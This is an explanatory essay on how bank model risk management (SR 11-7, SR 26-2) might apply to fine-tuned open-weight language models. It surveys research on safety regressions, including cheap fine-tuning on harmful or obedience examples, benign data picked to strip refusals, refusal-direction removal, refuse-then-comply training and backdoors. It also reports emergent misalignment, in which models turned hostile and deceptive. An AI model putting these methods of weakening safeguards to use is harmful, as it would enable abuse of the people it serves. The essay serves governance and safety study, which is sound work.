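# Lessons from bank model risk management for governing fine-tuned foundation models

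## How banks govern models and how firms adapt open ones

Model risk management (MRM) is the set of policies and controls a bank uses to limit harm from wrong or misused models. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, value bonds, set aside capital and flag suspicious payments. Since 2011, US supervisors have expected banks to keep a list of these models, have independent staff test them, monitor them in use and subject them to expert criticism. Many kinds of firms now face a related problem when they download an openly released language model, train it further on their own examples and use the result. The extra training can weaken the model's safety behavior, which is its tendency to refuse harmful requests and stay within legal and ethical limits in its answers and actions. Whether a bank's controls would catch this loss depends on how they work and what the extra training changes.

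### Model risk

Credit-scoring software can run as designed and still do harm if its estimates are wrong and a bank acts on them. Suppose a bank lends $10,000 to each of 10,000 people, and the software estimates their average chance of default at 2%. Bankers compute expected loss as the chance of default, times the share of a loan lost in a default, times the amount owed. If the bank recovers 40% of each defaulted loan, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.6 × $100 million, or $1.2 million, and the bank sets its interest rates to cover it. If 4% of the borrowers then default, the loss doubles to $2.4 million, and the bank has already made the loans at interest rates too low to cover it.

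An accurate score can do similar damage if the bank uses it for people it wasn't built for. A score built from the records of salaried employees may be useless for the self-employed, even if the bank calculates it correctly.

Both cases fall under the definition of model risk in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The 2011 guidance, which bankers call SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number, defines model risk as "the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs". A model is a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. Its three components bring in data and assumptions, do the calculation, and report the result in a form that a manager can use.

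### Why supervisors wrote SR 11-7

Financial firms had lost heavily by relying on models well before 2011. *Model Risk and the Great Financial Crisis* (Brown, McGourty and Schuermann, 2015) gives the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. In a typical trade, the fund bought corporate bonds and bet against US Treasuries as a hedge. It assumed a correlation of about 96% between the two, which implied a monthly volatility of about 8.1%. At a correlation of 85%, volatility would have been 19.2%, and the actual correlation had dropped to 75% only six years earlier.

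In May 2000 the OCC told national banks to validate their models. Its bulletin, *Risk Modeling* (2000), reported several cases in which decision makers had relied on wrong estimates or read too much into a model's results, and many more in which a bank avoided large losses only by luck. It also warned that a modest change to one assumption could hide a trading loss, or a breach of a risk limit, from senior managers.

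Validation alone did not protect banks in 2008. Large banks used "economic capital" models to estimate how much money they needed to survive a very bad year, and typically set them to allow about a 0.05% chance of failure a year, or once in 2,000 years. Of 16 institutions that had published such estimates, four lost at least one and a half times the estimated amount in a single year of the crisis. Banks also widely used the Gaussian copula, which estimated how likely many loans were to default together but treated the correlation between them as fixed, a known flaw. Investment banks regularly telephoned the Stanford economist Darrell Duffie about the formula, and each time he warned them that it did not suit risk management or valuation. Brown and colleagues attribute its wide use despite the flaw to a lack of governance. They are consultants who build and validate models, so they have an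 interest in that conclusion, but it is consistent with a trade-press account. *The beginning of the end for footloose modelling* reports that before the crisis a handful of validators signed off on models, and traders often controlled the ones they used.

The supervisors drew the same lesson. When the OCC (2011) announced the new guidance, Mark Levonian, its senior deputy comptroller for economics, said that many recent troubles came from improper use or weak internal governance. He compared model problems to car accidents, most of which are the driver's fault. SR 11-7 therefore kept validation at the center and added rules for development, use and oversight, so that controls cover a model from conception to retirement. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which excludes generative AI but keeps most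 of the earlier vocabulary.

### The path of a model through a bank

Developers first state in writing the score's only purpose, such as ranking applicants for car loans. They choose data that resemble the bank's customers, document their choices, and test the score on both ordinary and extreme applicants to find where it becomes unreliable.

The score also goes into the firm's model inventory, which lists every model in development or use with its owner, purpose and status. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted the entry to include restrictions on use, the source of the inputs, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validation.

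Next, people who did not build the model and do not gain from its approval test it. This independent validation has three parts.

- Conceptual soundness: validators ask whether the design makes sense. They read the developers' evidence, question the choice of variables and data, and change the inputs slightly to see whether the output jumps.
- Outcomes analysis: they compare the model's outputs with what later happened. For the credit score, they set predicted defaults against actual ones in a period that the developers did not use to build it.
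- Ongoing monitoring: the bank checks after release that the model still performs as expected, as customers, products and markets change.

Monitoring is formally part of validation, but it begins only when the model goes live, so it works as a separate control. Outcomes analysis can be slow, because a five-year loan takes up to five years to show whether the score was right. Under SR 11-7, a good fit to old data could not replace waiting for those results. The agencies asked banks to add early-warning measures over shorter periods, such as missed payments in the first months.

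If validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should keep the model out of use or allow it only under very tight constraints until the deficiencies are fixed. Once the model is in use, staff record the cases in which they override it, because frequent overrides suggest a problem with the model. Under the 2011 text, the bank reviews each model at least once a year. Validators also reassess a model after any material change. A retired model stays in the inventory for a while.

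Brown and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a model could take several months to build and another four to eight weeks to validate, and large banks had often built 50 to 150 models for the Federal Reserve's annual stress test alone.

Effective challenge, which applies at every stage, is critical review by experts with the independence and standing to force changes. The agencies broke it down into incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch lacks the right incentives. Duffie, on the telephone, was competent but had no influence over what the banks did next.

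The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a handbook for examiners that the OCC withdrew in 2026, describes how four groups share the work of governing models. The model owner, usually a manager in the business that uses the model, is accountable for its use and performance and must report new or changed models promptly. Validators sit in a separate risk department and have the authority to restrict a model's use. Internal audit checks that the inventory is complete, that validations happen on time, and that validators have reason to report bad news, but it does not repeat the validators' tests. Outside examiners, who work for the supervisors, then assess the whole arrangement, including whether the people who challenge models have real authority in the bank. According to the handbook, developers and validators have very similar skills, so they tend to consult one another informally, which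 can weaken the independence that validation depends on.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that nothing in model risk management is intrinsically financial, and that it applies wherever an institution hands important decisions to a model and bears the consequences of its errors. Staff at some banks have already tried it on language models. At Wells Fargo, Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, lay out nearly the same process for a system that writes text. Independent assessors rate the risk of the proposed use, developers build and test the system, validators test it again, and monitoring follows deployment. The process includes one step that a credit score doesn't need, because the developers start from a model that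 someone else has trained and must decide whether to steer it with instructions or fine-tune it.

### Foundation models and open weights

A foundation model is a large model trained on a very broad collection of text, and often images, so that it can serve many purposes. Its weights, also called parameters, are billions of numbers learned in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Some developers keep the weights to themselves and sell access to the model over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and alter. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) consider "open-weight" the most precise current term because many such models have licenses or undisclosed training data that would keep them from counting as open source.

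By March 2026, users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 942 million times and Meta's Llama models 476 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In February 2026, Qwen was the starting point for 69% of the new fine-tuned versions and other adaptations that Lambert and Brand tracked there, compared with 11% for Llama. Downloads are a poor measure of use. They can overstate it because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, and understate it because a large company may fetch a file once and serve millions of customers from its own machines.

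One released model can have many derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, including a single IBM model with 146 derivatives. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads go to models that have been altered two or more times. A firm that picks a popular model from the site may therefore start from a version that a stranger has already changed. Here "base model" means the safety-trained open-weight model as its developer released it, though engineers often use the term for a model that has had no safety training.

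### Fine-tuning and adapters

Developers train safety behavior into a model late in its development. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including instructions for a crime. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers, including refusals. Often the developer also uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers. The developer trains a second model to predict which answer people prefer, then adjusts the first model so that its answers score well with the second. These later stages change the same weights that hold the model's grammar and general knowledge, so they add no separate safety component that a firm could inspect or lock.

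Fine-tuning by a firm continues this process with the firm's own examples. Each example pairs an input *x* with a desired output *y*, such as a customer's complaint and a good reply. Training software repeatedly measures how unlikely the desired output is under the model and adjusts the weights to make it more likely. It usually does this by minimizing the sum of −log *p*(*y* | *x*) over all the examples, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the output for that input. The sum includes refusals only if the firm has put some among its examples.

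Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which is expensive for a model with billions of them. A cheaper option for most firms is an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behavior while the original weights stay frozen. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), trains two thin matrices for each large one it adapts. For example, a weight matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds almost 16.8 million numbers. LoRA might add a matrix *B* of 4,096 by 8 and a matrix *A* of 8 by 4,096, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. Training changes only the 65,536 numbers in *A* and *B*, 256 times fewer than in *W*. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) similarly puts the usual saving at two to three orders of magnitude, with a small loss in quality. A variant that also compresses the frozen weights lets a firm fine-tune a model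 of 65 billion parameters on a single graphics card.

An adapter can change a model's behavior outside the subject it was trained on. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) gives the example of an adapter that teaches a company's search tool that "AR" means accounts receivable while preserving the core model's general knowledge. The frozen weights *W* remain unchanged on disk, but the adapted model uses *W* + *BA* to answer every request, including those unrelated to accounting. Nothing in the arithmetic confines the change to the subject of the training examples.

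### Why a firm fine-tunes

A firm can adapt a model without changing its weights. It can write a prompt, which is a set of instructions sent with each request. It can also use retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in the firm's documents and sends them to the model with the question. Retrieval has become the default for questions about a firm's own documents, but if the software finds the wrong passage, the model will repeat it.

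*Strategic Decision Framework for Enterprise LLM Adoption* (2025) recommends retrieval where facts change often, and fine-tuning where a task differs greatly from what the model saw in pre-training or where the firm wants a different style of response. OpenAI lists four advantages of fine-tuning over prompting, as relayed in *The Empowerment of Science of Science by Large Language Models* (2025): better results, room for more examples than a prompt can hold, shorter prompts and faster replies. The last two matter to a firm that handles a million requests a day. Firms can also give retrieved documents to a fine-tuned model.

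*Wnuan* (2026) describes a fairly careful example of fine-tuning. The developers turn a company's documents into questions and answers, fine-tune a model on these and some general-purpose examples, and then train it again on the questions it still gets wrong. A panel of other models grades the answers, and the developers calibrate the grading against a human expert's judgments. All of this work is meant to ensure that the model answers the company's questions correctly.

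A bank might fine-tune an open model in much the same way for its complaints desk, using several thousand past letters as examples. Hardly any of those letters would contain a refusal, because complaints staff seldom receive requests they should refuse. Suppose the fine-tuned model writes better letters than the base model, which is what its owner measures, but is also more likely to help someone forge a payslip. Would the bank's inventory, independent validation, ongoing monitoring or effective challenge catch that change?

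## What fine-tuning does to safety behavior

A safety regression is a loss of safety behavior between the base model and the fine-tuned version, such as when a complaints-desk model becomes more willing to help with forged payslips. Researchers test for regressions by sending both versions the same harmful requests and comparing their refusal rates, the share of requests each declines. Some models became slightly safer after fine-tuning, while others answered most of the requests they had previously refused. Knowing the purpose of the training does little to help a firm predict which result it will get.

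### The experiments of 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested what happens to safety behavior when a customer fine-tunes a safety-trained model. They used Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI let customers fine-tune without seeing the weights. Both models are now obsolete, but later studies follow much the same design. The researchers drew 11 categories of prohibited use from the two companies' usage policies and collected 30 harmful requests for each. GPT-4, a stronger model, then graded the answers to all 330 requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful.

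The researchers trained the models on three kinds of data. The first was 10 to 100 openly harmful requests with answers that complied. The second was ten examples they wrote to give the model a new identity as an assistant that puts obedience first, with nothing openly harmful in them. The third was ordinary public collections of harmless instructions and helpful answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly.

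Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it answer nearly any harmful request, including requests unlike those in the examples. Ten examples that taught obedience had much the same effect on both models tested, and a filter that screens training data for harmful content could have missed them. Fine-tuning on harmless datasets also weakened both models' safety behavior, but less.

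A bank has no reason to train on harmful examples, so the result for harmless data matters most to it. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model to make a chatbot for high school students. The company trusts the original developer's safety training, takes no precautions of its own and does not notice that fine-tuning has made the model less safe. A perfect safety record for the base model would not protect this company, because its students use the fine-tuned model.

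### Medical models

Developers have released many medical versions of open-weight models, which makes medicine a good place to compare different fine-tunes. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,100 medical requests that a model should refuse or steer toward safe advice. The requests cover ten subjects, including covert poisoning, lethal overdoses and dangerous drug combinations. About 40% of them have a professional pretext, such as a toxicology report. A model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family graded the answers. It marked as unsafe any answer that contained unsafe medical content, and separately counted those that gave concrete instructions someone could use to do harm.

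| Model | Unsafe answers | Answers with usable harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is Meta's safety-trained model, and the other three are medical models built on Llama 3.1. UltraMedical gave unsafe answers to 92.7% of requests about anesthesia for illegal organ removal, compared with 11.8% for Meta's model.

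If the UltraMedical team started from the version of Llama without safety training, some of the 61.2% reflects safety behavior that nobody had added, rather than behavior that fine-tuning removed. Either way, a firm that downloaded UltraMedical and assumed it was as safe as Meta's safety-trained model would be wrong.

Li and colleagues suggest that the training objective explains why one medical model reached only 4.8%, but this is a guess because they compared finished public models rather than varying only the objective. Their results for Qwen suggest that the safety of the starting model also matters. The Aloe project's medical version of Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 22.6% of the requests, compared with 20.7% for the general version. Aloe's medical version of Llama ended up at nearly the same level, but the safety-trained Llama it was built from had started with a much lower rate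 of unsafe answers.

UltraMedical was safer than its general counterpart in tests with a simulated hospital robot. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) put 72 models in charge of the robot and gave each one 270 harmful commands, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. The model had to either refuse or reply with an instruction in a fixed computer format. A response counted as a violation if a grading model found that it broke at least one of the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

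The study paired 14 medical models with their general counterparts. The medical model had the lower violation rate in seven pairs. On average, the medical models' rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. In Google's Med-Gemma family, the small model was less safe than its counterpart and the large model was safer.

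Both studies found UltraMedical unsafe, but they disagree about whether fine-tuning made it safer, mainly because they start from different baselines. Meta's general model gave almost no unsafe answers to the written medical questions, so fine-tuning could hardly improve its results. As robot controllers, all models in the Llama family, including UltraMedical, broke the rules more than 60% of the time. This left plenty of room for improvement, but even the "safer" UltraMedical models were still unsafe in most cases.

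Nakao and Takemoto suggest that the baselines may differ because safety training carries over poorly from conversation to fixed formats. A model that refuses a request in a chat may comply when it has to return a command. The medical training may also have made UltraMedical worse at writing robot commands, which would lower its violation rate without making it more cautious.

### Public fine-tunes of small models

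In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited publicly shared derivatives of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They surveyed about 2,700 derivatives of four popular small models on Hugging Face and chose a varied, well-documented handful. They then tested the models on 12,538 prompts from 15 public tests, and three other models voted on each answer.

The Llama derivatives scored on average 4.9 points below Meta's safety-trained model on a 100-point safety scale. This average includes Meta's version with no safety training, which is not a fine-tune. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points. The four Qwen derivatives showed no loss on average.

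Individual results varied much more than these averages suggest. Sushi-Coder, a Qwen derivative for programming, lost 13.5 points on safety, while Vikhr-Instruct, a Llama derivative, gained 6.2. A Qwen derivative for calling other software gained 18.5 points, but its score for accepting harmless requests fell by almost 30. Much of its apparent safety may therefore be a general reluctance to answer, which would make it unsuitable for handling complaints.

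Han and Takahashi included some deliberately unsafe versions and favored well-documented models, so their averages do not describe a typical downloaded model. Their results still suggest that a model's stated purpose is a poor guide to its safety. A Llama derivative whose maker had tried to remove its refusals lost 1.9 points, while one made for writing code lost 3.1.

### Harmless training data

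Most firms will train on their own ordinary documents, and the evidence on harmless data is more reassuring than the UltraMedical result. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026), Paramkusham trained adapters for three small models on public healthcare, legal and financial data, using roughly 9,500 to 15,000 examples each time. He then sent each model 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and counted how many it did not refuse.

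TinyLlama, one of the three models, had refused none of the requests before fine-tuning, so it had no safety behavior to lose. For the two safety-trained models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the share of requests not refused rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest rise was for Gemma on healthcare data, from 1.5% to 11.8%. On clean financial data, the closest to what a bank would use, the share rose from 1.5% to 4.3% for Gemma and from 8.5% to 11.2% for Llama. When Paramkusham added misleading statements to the training data, the results did not get consistently worse.

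The first version of his paper reported that Llama, after training on legal text, did not refuse 70.2% of the harmful requests. The scoring software was searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" with a straight apostrophe, and it missed refusals in which the model wrote a curly one. Correcting the apostrophes lowered the figure to 10.2%. Similar measurement errors may explain some of the regressions reported in the literature, and they could also hide real ones.

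Harmless data can do more damage when it teaches a model to answer requests that it tended to refuse. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared such data with ordinary instructions on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Answers to harmful requests were graded from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit help. After training on ordinary instructions, the models averaged between 1.00 and 1.13 on AdvBench, another public collection of harmful requests. After training on harmless requests that each model had been inclined to refuse, paired with harmless answers, they averaged between 2.08 and 2.82. Training on openly harmful data raised the averages above 4.5.

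An automated filter found nothing harmful in the training examples that did this damage. The damage would also have been hard to notice in everyday use, since one of the models refused 3.0% of ordinary requests before training and 3.5% after. The researchers built the examples to produce a large effect, so a firm's own data would probably have a smaller one. Still, a bank could cause some of the same damage unintentionally. Its staff might find that a model refuses legitimate questions about money laundering, and try to correct this by training it on several hundred examples of helpful answers.

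The choice of harmless examples can matter more than their number. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned models that answer spoken questions. One of them, Kimi-Audio, gave harmful answers to 4.6% of spoken harmful requests before fine-tuning. Training on a random quarter of a harmless set of questions raised this rate to 5.4%. A random half lowered it to 2.9%, and a random three-quarters raised it to 32.7%. Training on the quarter closest in meaning to harmful requests raised it to 87.1%.

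The other two models that Roh and colleagues tested were less fragile. Their worst results on the same training set were 32% and 38%, and the kind of resemblance that did the most damage varied by model. Banks hold a lot of harmless text about crime, including fraud reports and sanctions rules. None of these studies tested whether such text resembles harmful requests closely enough to have a similar effect, but a bank would be unwise to treat it as ordinary training data.

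### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, and training on a narrow task can also change how it behaves when nobody asks for anything harmful. Researchers call this second effect emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models only to write insecure code. The models then expressed hostility to humans, gave malicious advice about everyday life and acted deceptively on subjects far from programming.

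In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) found the same effect in a model that handles both images and text. They trained an adapter for Gemma3-4B on photographs of faces paired with racially stereotyped answers. Then they tested the model with general questions about 250 unrelated images and with 150 unrelated text prompts. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question.

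With the adapter size used in most of the tests, the fine-tuned model's average misalignment score was 70.7 on the image questions and 41.2 on text alone. The original model had scored 1.4 on the image questions. A developer who tested the fine-tuned model only with text would have seen a serious problem but underestimated it. With the smallest adapter, the text tests showed almost no misalignment, even though the image tests already showed it clearly.

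The training data in this experiment were harmful, so the result does not show that a bank's harmless letters would have such an effect. But misalignment also rose sharply when only a tenth of the examples were harmful, and a firm's old records can contain misconduct that nobody has labeled. If some of the bank's past letters misled customers about their right to compensation, training a model on the archive would teach it a narrow kind of dishonesty. It is unclear whether that dishonesty would spread to other subjects, and mild misconduct might well spread less than the crude stereotypes in the experiment.

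### Why training weakens safety

In 2023, Qi and colleagues proposed two possible causes for the loss of safety behavior during fine-tuning. The model may forget some of its earlier safety training as it learns a new task, or training for helpfulness may conflict with caution. Later researchers have tried to find where in the model the loss occurs.

Fine-tuning may weaken safety behavior by changing how answers begin. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. An answer that opens with "I can't help" therefore usually continues as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure" usually continues with help. According to Paramkusham's summary, a 2025 paper by Qi and a different group of colleagues showed that the effects of safety training are often concentrated in these first few tokens. Fine-tuning on thousands of helpful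 letters would then make a helpful opening more likely for every request, including harmful ones, and the rest of the answer would follow from it.

The opening of a response cannot fully explain a model's safety behavior. *Safety Offset Learning* describes work by Kazdan and colleagues (2026), who trained models to begin with a refusal and then comply. Their method got past defenses that protect only the first tokens.

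According to another account, refusal depends on one or a few directions in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it reads a request. Researchers find a direction associated with refusal by averaging the activations for many harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. When Arditi and colleagues removed this direction from Qwen chat models, the models complied with up to about 80% of harmful test requests, according to Han and Takahashi. Fine-tuning that happened to disturb the same direction could make a model lose refusals while keeping its other abilities.

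If fine-tuning weakens safety by turning a model's refusal direction, the models whose direction turned furthest should show the largest safety losses. Han and Takahashi tested this by computing the cosine of the angle between each derivative's refusal direction and its base model's. A cosine of 1 means the direction has not moved, and 0 means it has turned 90 degrees. The cosines for the Llama derivatives ranged from 0.18 to 1.00, but they predicted overall deterioration only weakly. Sushi-Coder's direction had hardly moved, yet the model lost 13.5 points on safety. The test is indirect because the measure of overall deterioration also included general knowledge and excessive refusals.

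Ponkshe and colleagues, whom Paramkusham cites, found that the directions in a model's weights that matter for safety overlap with those that matter for general ability. A firm may therefore be unable to freeze the safety directions and train the rest.

The audio experiments suggest that a model can stop refusing harmful requests while still being able to detect them. The part of these models that converts sound into numbers stays frozen during fine-tuning, so any loss must arise in the language model that receives its output. Roh and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models' activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the later layers no longer turned that distinction into a refusal. They argue that fine-tuning a text model can damage both detection and refusal.

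A third group of researchers followed the weights during training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, start from the weights before fine-tuning, θ₀, and the weights after *t* steps, θₜ. The change so far is Δθₜ = θₜ − θ₀. They also trained a copy of the model on harmful data and took the difference between its weights and θ₀ as a "danger direction", *V*. The quantity

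*p*(*t*) = Δθₜ · *V* / ‖*V*‖

measures how far training has moved the weights in that direction. If *V* pointed due east, *p*(*t*) would be the distance traveled east, whatever the movement north or south.

They then trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly. Early in the run, *p*(*t*) rose from 0 to about 6, while a separate safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the drift slowed, but the score dropped below 1. The researchers conclude that a model can tolerate some drift within a safe region but loses its safety quickly once it leaves. The weights hardly moved along the direction of safety training, so fine-tuning did not simply reverse that training.

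This may help explain why ordinary instructions did so little harm in *Safety Offset Learning*, where the training sets usually had 1,000 examples. But the two studies used different models, data and safety scores, so the number of examples is only one possible reason.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues produced the danger direction by supervised fine-tuning, the same method they used for the harmless run, while their safety direction came from training on preferences. Some of the movement toward "danger" may therefore be common to any supervised fine-tuning. *Safety Offset Learning* gives a reason to suspect this. In the matrices compared there, the weight changes from ordinary instructions had a cosine of 0.29 with those from one harmful data set, and the changes from the damaging harmless examples had a cosine of 0.30 with the same harmful data set. The overall direction of movement barely separated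 data that weakened the model from data that did not.

### The part played by training settings

If a model can tolerate some drift, a firm that trains it more gently might lose little of its safety behavior. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Kim et al., 2025) attributes much of the reported loss to poor training settings, which would make the loss largely avoidable. One such setting is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step.

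Gulati and Raval's results support part of the claim. They varied the size of the adapter while keeping the data and the number of examples fixed, and misalignment rose with size, from a score of 1.2 on text questions with the smallest adapter to 41.2 with one 16 times larger. Paramkusham also cites Fraser and colleagues, who found that seemingly trivial changes to a fine-tuning set-up could substantially alter a model's safety results.

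Training settings cannot fully explain how fine-tuning affects safety behavior. Paramkusham used the same learning rate as Gulati and Raval, 0.0002, but lowered it as training went on, and they reported very different outcomes. Their data differed far more than their settings, since Paramkusham trained on professional texts and Gulati and Raval trained on racial stereotypes. In the audio experiments, training on a different selection from the same harmless questions raised Kimi-Audio's rate of harmful answers from 5% to 87%.

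The evidence as a whole suggests that careful fine-tuning on ordinary business text will cause a modest loss of safety, but a firm cannot rule out much larger losses by reading its training data. Most of the experiments used models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest open-weight models, so the losses may differ in size for larger models. In the robot tests, larger and newer open-weight models broke the rules less often, but being safer before fine-tuning does not mean a model will stay safe afterward. Researchers have proposed ways to repair weakened models, with mixed results.

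### Kinds of regression

A bank's controls would have to catch at least three kinds of safety regression, and a test that finds one can miss another.

- A broad regression lowers refusals across many subjects. GPT-3.5 Turbo suffered one after ten harmful examples. Emergent misalignment is broad too, but it can appear in answers to innocent questions, which a count of refusals would not cover.
- A domain-specific regression is concentrated in one subject. In Han and Takahashi's audit, a Qwen derivative called DynaGuard scored slightly better than its base model on general harmful requests, but 4.3 points worse on tests of help with cyberattacks. For a bank, the equivalent might be a model that still refuses to explain how to make a weapon but helps a customer hide the source of a deposit.
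- A trigger-dependent regression appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, format or type of content. Someone can plant one deliberately, which researchers call a backdoor, and Qi and colleagues warned that backdoors could defeat safety audits. A similar gap can also arise by accident, as when Gulati and Raval's model with the smallest adapter passed text tests and failed once the questions came with images.

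## Whether banking rules cover a fine-tuned model

The main US banking guidance on models, SR 26-2 (April 2026), does not call for testing fine-tuned models for these regressions. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision. But the exclusion appears in a single footnote, the guidance defines neither term, and a bank's legal duties continue whether or not the guidance covers its model. Whether any rule calls for the test also depends on what the model does, who uses it and in which country.

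### What SR 26-2 covers

The Federal Reserve and other bank regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The definition includes credit scores but excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet that adds up loan balances. Software that rejects every applicant under 18 also falls outside the definition, because it follows a fixed rule with no statistical theory behind it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists the narrower definition among the main changes from SR 11-7, which did not require a model to be complex.

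The phrase "quantitative estimates" dates from 2011 and doesn't clearly fit a language model. The model estimates the probability of each next token, but the bank uses the finished text, and a letter about a disputed fee doesn't estimate anything. Under SR 11-7, a compliance officer could have argued either that a language model was covered or that it wasn't.

The 2026 footnote mostly settles that argument. The agencies call generative and agentic AI models "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude them from the guidance, but confirm that its principles apply to other kinds of AI. They add that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance excludes. A bank therefore still has to decide how to control a chatbot, but SR 26-2 doesn't provide a method.

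The definition of model risk also changed. In 2011, its "adverse consequences" included damage to a bank's reputation, but the 2026 definition refers to adverse *financial* consequences. This matters for safety behavior because if a bank's chatbot helps someone forge a payslip, for example, the loss may fall on a different lender. The bank could still lose money later through lawsuits or lost customers, so the new definition doesn't exclude such harm, but it gives validators less reason to look for it.

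The agencies also expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, and they generally leave smaller banks to their own internal practices. But the guidance may still be relevant to a $12 billion bank if it relies on many complex models or does business well outside traditional community banking.

### What happens to a bank that ignores it

The agencies say that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance with it "will not result in supervisory criticism", which usually takes the form of a written finding that the bank's managers have to answer. Under a further footnote, however, the agencies may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. In US banking law, "unsafe or unsound" describes conduct so imprudent that it could cause a bank abnormal losses.

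Suppose an examiner finds that a bank never validated the model it uses to price mortgages. She can act if the neglect exposed the bank to serious losses or if the model led it to charge some customers unlawfully, but she cannot criticize the bank merely for departing from SR 26-2. She therefore needs more evidence than a missing validation report.

Some commentators doubt that the label "guidance" matters much. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send their rules to Congress before they take effect. The GAO's conclusion concerns this procedure and does not by itself make a bank liable for ignoring SR 11-7. The piece is stronger on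 the practical point that examiners will keep asking about models the guidance leaves out. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun to ask banks about AI in routine examinations.

### A model that scores loans

A bank with $200 billion in assets might fine-tune an open-weight model to read loan applications and estimate the chance of default. The output would be a quantitative estimate, and the bank is well over the size threshold. Whether SR 26-2 applies would then depend on whether the model is still "generative", which a detail of its design may determine.

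A language model's final layer normally gives a probability for each of 100,000 or more tokens. The bank's engineers could replace it with a layer that gives a single number for the chance of default, and fine-tune the model until that number is accurate. This version generates no text, so the bank would have a good argument that SR 26-2 covers it. The engineers could instead keep the original layer and train the model to write "4%", perhaps with a paragraph of reasons. That version is generative in the ordinary sense. Both versions could start from the same downloaded model and lead to the same lending decisions, and the guidance contains no test for telling them apart. A cautious compliance officer would treat both as covered.

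If SR 26-2 applies, its most useful passage is the one on products from outside suppliers. When a bank customizes a supplier's model, the agencies recommend that the bank document, justify and evaluate its adjustments as part of validation. Fine-tuning is one such adjustment. The agencies also warn that a bank may not receive the supplier's code, data or methods. With an open-weight model, the bank has all the weights but usually lacks the training data.

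The two designs also differ in the safety behavior they can lose. A model that can only return a number can neither refuse a harmful request nor comply with it, so the concern is whether it stays within the law, for example by not scoring applicants lower because of their race. The version that writes text can suffer any of the regressions that the experiments found. SR 26-2 therefore applies most clearly to the model that only returns a number, which has less safety behavior to lose.

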